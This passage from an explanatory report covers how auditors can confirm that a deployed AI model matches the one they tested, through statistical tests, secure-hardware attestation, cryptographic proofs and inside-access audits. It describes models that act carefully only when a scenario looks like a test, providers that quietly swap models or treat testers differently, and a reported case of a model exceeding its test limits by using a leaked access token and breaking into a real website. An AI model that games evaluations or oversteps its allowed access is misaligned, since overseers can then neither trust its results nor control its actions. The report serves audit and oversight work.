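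Thompson and colleagues didn't name the manufacturers or accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalizing from three cars. WVU Today (2015), their university's news service, later confirmed that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens. The road tests revealed a discrepancy, but regulators needed the company's help to establish the cause. After regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The company later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The university received about $69,387 for the project, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

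A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers to expect extra tests under any conditions that might occur in normal driving. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned that testing could take longer and put more miles on the test cars, but didn't tell manufacturers what the tests would be.

An AI company can recognize a test more easily than a carmaker can. Every request passes through its servers with information about the account that sent it, and testers can't run the model elsewhere. A company can also treat testers differently without meaning to deceive anyone. OpenAI, for example, has sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to a less capable model. A tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account may trigger such a measure and then record safer answers than a new user would get to a first harmful request.

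### The rank-based uniformity test

A dishonest provider could also serve the advertised model for most requests and a cheaper or altered one for the rest. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test for this that uses ordinary-looking prompts and sends each one only once. The tester needs a trusted copy of the advertised model. The test has four steps:

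1. The tester takes 100 prompts from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They send each prompt once to the service and 100 times to the trusted copy.
2. They score every answer by how unlikely its words are. At each position, the trusted copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
3. For each prompt, they work out where the service's answer falls among the trusted copy's 100 answers: r = (L + U × E)/100. Here L is the number of trusted answers with a lower score, E is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If L is 30, E is 10 and U is 0.5, then r is 0.35.
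4. They check whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model as the trusted copy, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the values of r should be evenly spread. If an altered model chooses unlikely words more often, too many values will be close to 1. To measure the unevenness, the tester sorts the n values from lowest to highest and calculates

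ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest value. With four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and ω² would be about 0.02. Values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would give about 0.38. That looks suspicious, but it is below the 0.46 or so needed for significance at the 5% level, so four prompts are too few.

Partial substitution is much harder to detect than full substitution. The expected squared distance from an even spread shrinks with the square of the share of requests affected, as does the distance in Model Equality Testing. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for small distances, the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to this squared distance. By that rule, detecting a provider that substitutes 10% of requests would take about 100 times as many prompts as detecting one that substitutes them all.

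The researchers simulated providers that made substitutions on anywhere from none to all of their requests, and measured how often the test raised an alarm. The table shows the detection rate averaged over all those shares, so 1 would mean that the test always caught even the smallest substitution. The test and Model Equality Testing, the method by Gao and colleagues, used the same number of requests to the service.

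| What the provider substituted | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same model with a hidden prompt to bypass its safeguards (six cases) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |
| Llama, 4-bit version | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral, 4-bit version | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma, 4-bit version | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama, 8-bit version | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral, 8-bit version | 0.049 | 0.090 |
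| Gemma, 8-bit version | 0.049 | 0.043 |

If detection jumped from never to always at a single point, a figure of 0.89 would put that point at about 11% of requests, and 0.392 at about 61%. Real detection rates rise more gradually, so these percentages are rough. For the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, the figure is no higher than the test's false-alarm rate, so the test practically never detected this milder quantization. The comparison also somewhat favours the rank-based test, because it used 10,000 answers from the trusted copy.

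The test raised an alarm in more than 96% of trials with a Llama model hosted by two real services, Nebius and Novita. It raised one in 6–9% of trials when the researchers ran the models themselves on different hardware. The hosts' versions clearly behaved differently, though not necessarily because anyone had swapped the model. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried the test against a provider that knows how it works.

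The test's main limitation is that it needs a trusted copy of the model. The tester has to run this copy and read its token probabilities, which outsiders can't do for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra because the developer doesn't publish the weights. To test companies that resell closed models, Miao and colleagues use the developer's official API as the reference instead. This assumes that the official API serves the model the developer says it does, so their method can't check the developer itself.

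Testers can still look for unequal treatment without a trusted copy. They can send the same prompts from an account the developer knows belongs to an auditor and from several ordinary accounts. A difference could have an innocent cause, such as an A/B test or a faulty server, so testers would need to repeat the comparison with new accounts. If the answers match, both groups may be getting the same system, but it isn't necessarily the one described in the system card.

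### When the model itself reacts to a test

A model could also learn to treat tests differently from real requests, even if the company's servers handle both the same way. Its training data may include published safety tests, and artificial scenarios often have features that real requests lack, such as an invented company or a secret file placed where the model will easily find it. If training rewards careful behaviour in such scenarios, the model may learn to be careful mainly when those features are present. The developer might not know this, and its own safety tests would be misleading too.

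Comparing accounts wouldn't reveal this, because every account would use the same weights and the relevant difference would be in the prompts. Testers could instead write two versions of each scenario, one obviously artificial and one resembling real work, and compare how often the model misbehaves. They would need many pairs, because small differences in a scenario can change the model's behavior for other reasons, as Li and colleagues found.

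### Ways to make tests harder to recognize

Buying access through ordinary accounts is the closest equivalent to renting the cars. Subscriptions are cheap, but testers give up any extra access the developer offers to researchers and risk losing their accounts. Legal protection for testers could also reveal them to the developer if it required advance notice. The notice period that Abraham and Bucknall suggest would be safer if it began after the test.

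Testers can easily make a test of which model is running look like ordinary use, because any conversation will do. Safety tests are harder to disguise, since few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon. Testers can mix such requests with harmless ones, but then they have to send many more messages. If only 5% of their messages test a safeguard, 600 test prompts require 12,000 messages.

Private prompts protect against tuning, but the developer can record each prompt as soon as testers use it, so testers have to keep replacing them. If they replace the whole set, they can no longer compare two versions prompt by prompt, so they need more prompts to detect a difference. Testers could repeat some prompts and replace the rest, which would also show whether the model had improved only on the old ones.

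Keeping the prompts secret also prevents the developer and other researchers from checking whether the prompts were fair. Testers can publish a hash of the prompts before the test and the prompts themselves after retiring them. Anyone can then confirm that the testers didn't change the set after seeing the results.

Conversations donated by users show what the public received, and the developer couldn't have recognized them as part of a test when they took place. But people are more likely to donate a conversation that went badly. If 1% of conversations contain a dangerous answer and the people who receive one are ten times as likely to donate, about 9% of the donated conversations will contain one. Auditors therefore can't infer the overall failure rate from donations, and news coverage of a scandal could change who donates from one month to the next. Conversations about health or suicide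 may also identify the people who wrote them, so auditors need consent and have to remove personal details. They can then send the users' opening messages to a later version and compare its answers with the originals.

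## Can hardware or cryptography prove that the tested model is in use?

Outsiders who send test prompts have to infer what a service is running from its answers, and a company that recognizes the testers can mislead them. A cooperative developer could offer stronger evidence by publishing a cryptographic commitment before the safety tests and later proving that the system answering the public matches it. The commitment is a short string that ties the developer to one exact system without revealing anything about that system.

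Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write a commitment as

com = Commit(m; ρ),

where m is the content, such as the model's weights, and ρ is a random number that the developer keeps secret. One simple method is to hash the two together. A commitment has to be binding, so that the developer can't later claim it stood for something else, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the content from it. The random number makes it hiding. Without it, a competitor who guessed the wording of a short system prompt could hash the guess and see whether it matched.

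Replicate's content hashes are binding too, but customers have to trust Replicate to run the matching version. Secure hardware, a mathematical proof or random checks of a recorded computation could provide evidence that it does.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed-off environment with encrypted memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about what it is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give the general form:

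attestation = Sign(Hash(program), nonce).

The chip signs the attestation with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The nonce is a new random number that the outsider sends with each request, so a company can't change the program and then reuse an old attestation. The outsider checks the signature with the matching public key, then compares the hash in the attestation with the hash of the program they expect. The program can add other data to the signed statement, such as a hash of the weights it has loaded.

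Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use attestations to link a safety test to the replies that users receive. Their protocol has three steps:

1. **Preparing the model.** If the model is too big for the audit enclave, the developer sends an encrypted copy to an enclave that compresses it. The enclave publishes an attestation linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
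2. **Running the audit.** The developer sends the encrypted model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and prompts. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes an attestation in a public log, linking the score to the hashes of the model, program and prompts.
3. **Answering users.** Another enclave downloads the earlier attestations, loads the model and stops if the hash doesn't match. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

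This would be the complete chain of custody that Abraham and Bucknall could not find at any developer. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processors (GPUs) and little memory. They therefore used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit version on a GPU. In a toxicity test, it gave toxic answers to 2.4% of prompts, and the 16-bit version did so for 2.6%.

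The test could have missed even a doubling in toxicity, because the similar rates it found amount to only about 12 and 13 toxic answers out of 500. The protocol lets a developer serve the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, but the attestation doesn't prove that the two behave alike, only that the compressed model came from the full one.

The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, about a hundredth of the GPU's speed. At the prices listed in the paper, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's 12 cents. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPU support to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, although in 2025 the model still had to fit on a single GPU. Duddu and He report that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon now offer enclaves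 with GPU support.

Outsiders still have to trust the company that makes the hardware. In the prototype, that is Amazon, which also runs the servers. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, for example by tampering with how a machine addresses its memory. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 chips protect against. That exclusion matters here because the developer under scrutiny, or its cloud provider, has physical access to the machines. A developer could run the protocol on several makers' hardware so that outsiders could choose which to trust, but then a flaw in any maker's hardware could leak the weights.

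### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. It convinces an outsider that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In this case the statement is

y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the reply, F is the model's computation, x is the prompt, r is the random seed used to choose tokens, and W is the weights inside the published commitment. Anyone can check the proof without seeing W.

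*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira et al., 2025) outlines how such proofs work. The developer rewrites the computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, encodes the intermediate results as a polynomial and commits to it. The outsider then checks the polynomial's value at a few random points, which is enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. In a simplified example, the degree is about a million (2²⁰) and the outsider picks one of 2¹²⁴ possible points at random. A false polynomial would match the true one at that point with a probability of at most 2²⁰/2¹²⁴, or 2⁻¹⁰⁴.

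Checking a proof therefore takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using a system called DeepProve. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a rival system and compared it with FlashProve.

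| Model | Parameters | System | Amount proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.12 billion | DeepProve, on a CPU | 16 tokens | 104 s |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 billion | DeepProve, on a CPU | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | zkLLM | one inference | 388 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | Sable, on one GPU | 4,096 tokens | 85 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Sable, on one GPU | 4,096 tokens | 93 s |
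| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Sable, on one GPU | 16,384 tokens | 398 s |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | FlashProve, on one GPU | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s |

The last time is calculated from FlashProve's reported speed of 111 tokens per second. The rows differ in hardware and text length, so they show progress only roughly. Llama 4 Maverick is also easier to prove than its size suggests, because it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Even without this advantage, proving time can grow more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, the operations covered took only 8.3 times as long for a model with 104 times as many parameters.

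A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Few developers would pay to prove every reply, but they could prove a random sample. If a proof costs 80 times as much as a reply, proving one reply in a thousand raises the total cost by 8%. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind, IMMACULATE, in which the provider records all the other requests in a chain of hashes.

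Of the two new systems, FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a text, and no setting checks random sampling. Sable checks the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the model stopped, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but only tested the software that implements it.

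Both systems also replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, to avoid the variable rounding of ordinary arithmetic. On a standard text, the most likely next token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of texts. A long answer would therefore probably differ from the original model's at some point. For the proof to be meaningful, a developer would have to serve the whole-number version and run the safety tests on it too.

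Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to avoid this in *FlashProve-Next* by proving random pieces of the computation in the arithmetic the provider really uses, within a tolerance for rounding. The design takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. It needs this many because a dishonest provider could secretly generate proofs until the random choices missed its cheating. If half the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even after 2⁶⁴ attempts the provider's chance of success is only about 2⁻⁴¹.

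However, those settings let a provider falsify just under half of the work or the tokens without failing the check. Lowering that share to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. The largest model with a reported full proving time so far has only 0.6 billion parameters, and a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU.

### Recording the computation and checking parts of it

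A less demanding approach is to record how the model computed each reply and recompute random parts later. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called AFTUNE that does this. It divides the model's layers into blocks, saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next, and gives the customer hashes of those numbers. The customer later picks blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes each one from its saved input and compares the result with the saved output. A block is small enough for an enclave even when the whole model is too large. The provider has to hand over the hashes before it learns which blocks the customer will pick. Otherwise, it could compute only those blocks honestly.

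With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, recording made replies 4–15% slower and used about 1 to 4 megabytes of storage per request. Checking a block took 6 to 27 seconds. AFTUNE can also check whether a provider fine-tuned a model as agreed, but doing so made training 11–36% slower.

If a share q of the items is false and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

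Suppose a developer sends 1% of its requests to a cheaper model. An auditor who checks 300 random responses will catch at least one substitution with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Checking one block per response is usually enough, because replacing the whole model makes every block wrong. At AFTUNE's speeds, 300 checks would take one machine between half an hour and a little over two hours. If the developer substituted only 0.1% of responses, 300 checks would have about a 26% chance of catching one.

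The auditor has to draw the sample from all users' responses, since the developer could serve the right model only to the auditor's account. The developer could also leave the substituted responses out of the record. Customers can prevent this if they keep the hashes that came with their responses and confirm that the record contains them. Even then, random checks reveal a pattern of cheating but are unlikely to detect a single altered response.

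*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes even less computation, in which the provider reveals only the values along a random path through the network. Committing to the whole computation for Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. A single check is much weaker evidence than a full proof, but an auditor can run many.

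Rounding is a weakness of any method that recomputes a model's results. An enclave's numbers differ slightly from the original GPU's, so AFTUNE has to accept small differences. Jin and colleagues found that in a common 16-bit format, these differences could be as large as the alterations an attacker would need to change the model's output. They recommend 32-bit arithmetic for checking replies, which needs twice the memory. Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, may have found a better solution. He predicted the exact results that several generations of NVIDIA chips would produce, which would let a checker require an exact match.

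### How a model can pass a valid audit and still misbehave

Luck and colleagues show that cryptography can work perfectly and still certify a bad model. In their example, an insurance company wants to deny as many claims as possible but has to pass an accuracy test. It knows the test cases in advance, so it trains its model on those cases with the correct answers and on slightly altered copies of each one marked "deny". The model passes and then denies almost every real claim, even though the company can truthfully prove that the certified model is the one in use.

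In experiments, models built this way scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, though the method also worked in early tests on neural networks. Common statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't expose the trick. The researchers examined nine published certification schemes and found three vulnerable. Three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used public data, as the schemes' designers had suggested.

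Good results on the audit data do not necessarily carry over to real use. The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws new test cases at random, and then to prove how the committed model performs on them.

For an accuracy audit, Luck and colleagues bound the chance of a wrong verdict by 2·exp(−2nδ²), where n is the number of test cases and δ is a margin of error. The same bound could be used for a safety audit. If an auditor wants at most 2% of answers to be unsafe and uses 10,000 prompts with a margin of two percentage points, a model passes when no more than 4% of its answers are unsafe. The auditor can then be confident that the true rate is at most 6%. The chance of error is below 0.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. When failures are rare, the formula requires more prompts than a more exact calculation would.

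The guarantee holds only for prompts like those in the audit, but attackers look for unusual ones. The auditor also needs new prompts each time, because the developer sees them during the proof. The Attestable Audits protocol can keep prompts secret, but its prototype used public benchmarks, which a developer could have trained on.

### What the commitment leaves out

A hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, classifiers or router, so it would not have revealed the change in instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. A developer can also commit to hidden prompts and the sampling rule, as in Song's design, but external classifiers need a separate commitment that includes their thresholds.

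A router can send a request to a different model before the request reaches any enclave. With Attestable Audits, the reply would then carry another model's hash or no attestation, so a customer whose software checked for this would detect the switch. But the developer also writes the chatbot app, so its users would need independent software to check. There is also no commitment that can determine in advance what a model will find on the web.

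Any update to the committed parts, even a bug fix, changes the hash, so the old audit no longer applies. The computing for a repeat audit needn't cost much. At the Attestable Audits prototype's price, 600 prompts with 500-token answers would cost about $17, although one machine would need 45 hours to answer them. Auditing a frontier model would cost more, and people would still have to write new prompts and review the answers.

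A ban on unaudited changes could also delay urgent fixes, such as OpenAI's prompt edit to curb GPT-4o's flattery. A developer could instead publish the new commitment immediately, mark it as unaudited and complete the tests by a fixed deadline. Separate commitments for the weights, prompt and filters would show which component had changed, but the auditor should still test all the components together.

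Proof that the tested model is in use does not show that the model is safe. A perfect attestation would have confirmed that users were getting the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI had tested and approved. Scaramuzza and colleagues treat proofs as evidence for an auditor to weigh against the rules. To judge whether a developer followed its own procedures, auditors also need people to review its records.

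### Services that already use attestation

Some companies already use attestation, mainly to protect privacy. Schnabl and colleagues liken their public log to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices and lets outsiders inspect its software. This can reassure users about what happens to their data, but it doesn't show that a reply came from a model that was tested for safety.

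Tinfoil may come closer to proving that the tested model is in use. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey posted on GitHub, reports that the company's Modelwrap tool ties a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights into the enclave's attested hash. If this is accurate, Tinfoil's customers could confirm which weights they are using, but they would still need a safety evaluation that names the same hash.

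Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published an attestation design in June 2025. Anthropic's servers would get the keys they need only if a chip confirmed that they had started with the approved software. The two companies called the design an early sketch. noze argues in a post that the best evidence a company can show an auditor from a live service today is a log, and notes that Amazon's Bedrock doesn't record requests unless the customer switches logging on.

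## What can auditors with inside access check?

Auditors with inside access can read records that developers keep private, including test results, records of who approved a launch, and logs of which model, prompt and filters handled each request. They can also question the staff who wrote these records. With the logs, auditors could directly answer many questions that outsiders now have to approach through statistics.

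### What the records can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish about an update | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Which version ran on which product surface, and when | Changes that nobody logged |
| Launch approval | Who approved the update, when, and with which results in hand | Whether they read the results |
| Tests of rejected candidates | How many versions the developer tried, and whether it passed over a safer one | How the released version behaves |
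| A/B results | How much users preferred the update | Whether it was good for them |
| Classifier thresholds | Whether a filter became stricter or looser | How many dangerous requests now get through |
| System prompt history | The exact instructions in force at a given hour | How the model responded to them |
| Incident records | What went wrong, and when the developer knew | Failures that nobody noticed |
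| Staff interviews | Objections that nobody wrote down, and how staff make decisions in practice | Anything that staff forget or are afraid to say |

An auditor learns most by comparing these records. For OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, an auditor could compare the dates of the testers' notes, the employees' Slack messages and the launch approval, which would help establish what the people who approved the update knew. The results for rejected versions would show whether a less flattering one was available and how much user approval OpenAI would have lost by choosing it.

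Incident records matter because the public usually has only the developer's summary. In 2026 OpenAI described unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. An auditor could check whether the old version fails the new tests and whether the strengthened version passed them before staff regained access.

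The developer writes all these records, so an auditor also needs evidence that the developer can't easily edit. Outsiders who monitor the model for changes can provide some. If a public monitor raised an alarm on 3 March and the log has no entry for that week, the developer should explain the discrepancy.

### Auditing one update

Suppose a developer has promised to rerun its safety tests before any update that affects how its chatbot handles dangerous requests. In March it retrains the model to refuse less often and loosens a filter. An auditor who arrives in June could proceed as follows:

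1. Get the text of the promise as it stood on launch day, along with any internal guidance on how to read it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor would want to know when OpenAI's staff first adopted the company's reading of the clause.
2. Compare the system before and after the update, including the weights, prompt, filter thresholds and routing rules. The auditor should copy these from the servers that answer customers instead of relying on a summary that staff have prepared.
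3. Compare the hash of the version that the developer tested with the hash of the version it released. If they differ, the test results describe another system.
4. Put the events in order. The tests should have finished before the approval, and the person who approved the launch should have had the results. Interviews can reveal whether anyone objected.
5. Rerun a sample of the developer's tests on both versions, then test both with new prompts that the developer has never seen.

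Inside access makes the last step more informative because the auditor can switch the filter off and measure each safeguard separately. Suppose the old filter missed 5% of dangerous requests and the old model answered 10% of those that reached it. Users then got a dangerous answer to 0.5% of such requests. If the new filter misses 10% and the new model answers 20%, that share rises to 2%. Two teams could each report that their safeguard's failures had doubled without anyone noticing that users were getting dangerous answers four times as often. The true share may be higher, since a cleverly worded request can defeat both safeguards, so the auditor also has to test the complete system.

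The auditor might find that the developer ran every test it had promised, on the right version and before the launch, but released the update despite worse results because its framework set no limit on how far they could fall. The developer would have followed its rules and deployed the version it tested, so a single verdict of "passed" would hide the fact that the system had become less safe.

### Four levels of assurance

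*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would have more work if developers adopted the proposal.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, is an audit of one system that typically takes a few weeks. Auditors can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning and turn its safety classifiers on and off. They also get a limited set of internal documents and may interview key staff, but they accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They could find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or an obvious mismatch between a policy and the company's records, but they would probably not notice if those records didn't match what staff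 do.

An audit at AAL-2, the moderate assurance level, takes months. Auditors see samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and information about past incidents, and they interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. AAL-2 is therefore the first level that covers all three claims about an update.

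Auditors examine only a sample of updates, so they can miss skipped tests. If a developer made 50 updates in a year and skipped a required test for five of them, an auditor who examined ten at random would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of those five. Auditors also assume that the company isn't hiding anything.

At AAL-3, high assurance, the lead auditor stays for several years, has full access to every model and may examine any system or decision. Auditors review major launches as they happen, and automated monitoring checks for undisclosed training and drifting behaviour, so the auditors would have a good chance of catching an unlogged update. Somebody other than the audited company has to pay the auditors.

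AAL-4 (very high assurance) assumes that the company may be trying to deceive its auditors. It adds tamper-evident logs, attestation by secure hardware, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and several audit teams that work independently of one another. The researchers intend it for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at that point and AAL-4 infeasible.

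The proposal calls for auditing the whole company. A developer runs many systems, including internal tools and special versions for particular customers, so an audit of only the flagship chatbot could be accurate and still miss a riskier product. The product a hospital uses may be one of those special versions.

### Keeping an audit current

An audit of a chatbot can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would assess the parts that change slowly, such as safety culture and the procedure for approving launches, once or twice a year. A release, a round of retraining or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as filter settings and the API's behaviour.

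Each finding would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. Similarly, aviation regulators require an organization to apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

Nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a material change to an AI system. If every edit to a system prompt cancelled the certificate, customers would soon ignore its status. But the certificate would have stayed valid after the July 2025 change to Grok's instructions if only a new model could cancel it. One option is to require an automatic retest after any change to a safety instruction, filter threshold or routing rule, and to suspend the certificate only if the result falls below a limit agreed in advance.

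### Compliance reviews and internal audit

A compliance review is narrower than the frontier AI audits Brundage and colleagues propose. At set intervals, an outside reviewer checks whether the developer did what its safety framework required. Such a review could have examined the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it would have revealed little about GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's framework doesn't cover. Frontier AI audits would also check whether a company follows the law and good industry practice, and would cover harms such as emotional dependence and self-harm.

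Audits are also limited by their timing. An annual review of GPT-4o would have covered mostly versions that customers no longer used. It could still have established whether OpenAI kept its promises, which matters for how far to trust its next promises.

Internal auditors are employees with some independence from the teams that build products. They don't have to negotiate for access, and they could check every update before it goes out. But they work for the company they are judging, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider them independent enough to reassure outsiders, citing the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own work. Internal audit would still make an outside audit cheaper, because the outside auditor could check a sample of the internal auditors' work instead of starting from nothing. Judging by Stelling and colleagues' scores, many developers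 don't appear to have internal auditors.

### What outside reviewers have examined so far

Most published work by outside evaluators concerns the launch of a new model or a company's overall risk. Before OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the American and British government AI institutes, METR and the security company Pattern Labs all tested it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. The British institute also got an early version of the safeguards. This access lets testers check whether a problem they reported is gone by launch, but it doesn't cover later updates.

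Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the two institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. They also found that, as of December 2025, companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks.

METR examined more of the company's records in its reviews of Anthropic. For a review of a pilot risk report in 2025, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

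METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

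The other review drew on the private report and extensive non-public data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic let them publish this disagreement.

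The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

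*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what a reader of the private report could learn. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. A developer could similarly describe an update as causing "no significant regression", and only someone with the internal figures would know how close it had come to causing one.

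None of these reviews compared a product before and after an ordinary update. METR also investigated the summer 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and published a detailed report in late August.

### Disputes over access

In November 2025, OpenAI published an account of its work with external testers that included some of the confidentiality and publication terms governing that work. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, recommends ways to design sound tests of capabilities and safeguards. Two accidents that summer led the company to reconsider the conditions under which outsiders test its models.

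OpenAI (2026) described both on 4 August. The UK AI Security Institute had been testing whether models could attack simulated computer networks. It had switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the models' underlying ability and allowed internet access so that they could download tools. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. At Irregular, a security company, a configuration error connected a test to the internet. The test's invented target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

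OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on a test's scope, assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and decides when a test must stop, and said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation. Stricter isolation seems reasonable after such accidents. But an auditor can't measure what a filter contributes without switching it off, so a developer that refused requests for weaker safeguards too readily would make its updates harder to check.

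In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

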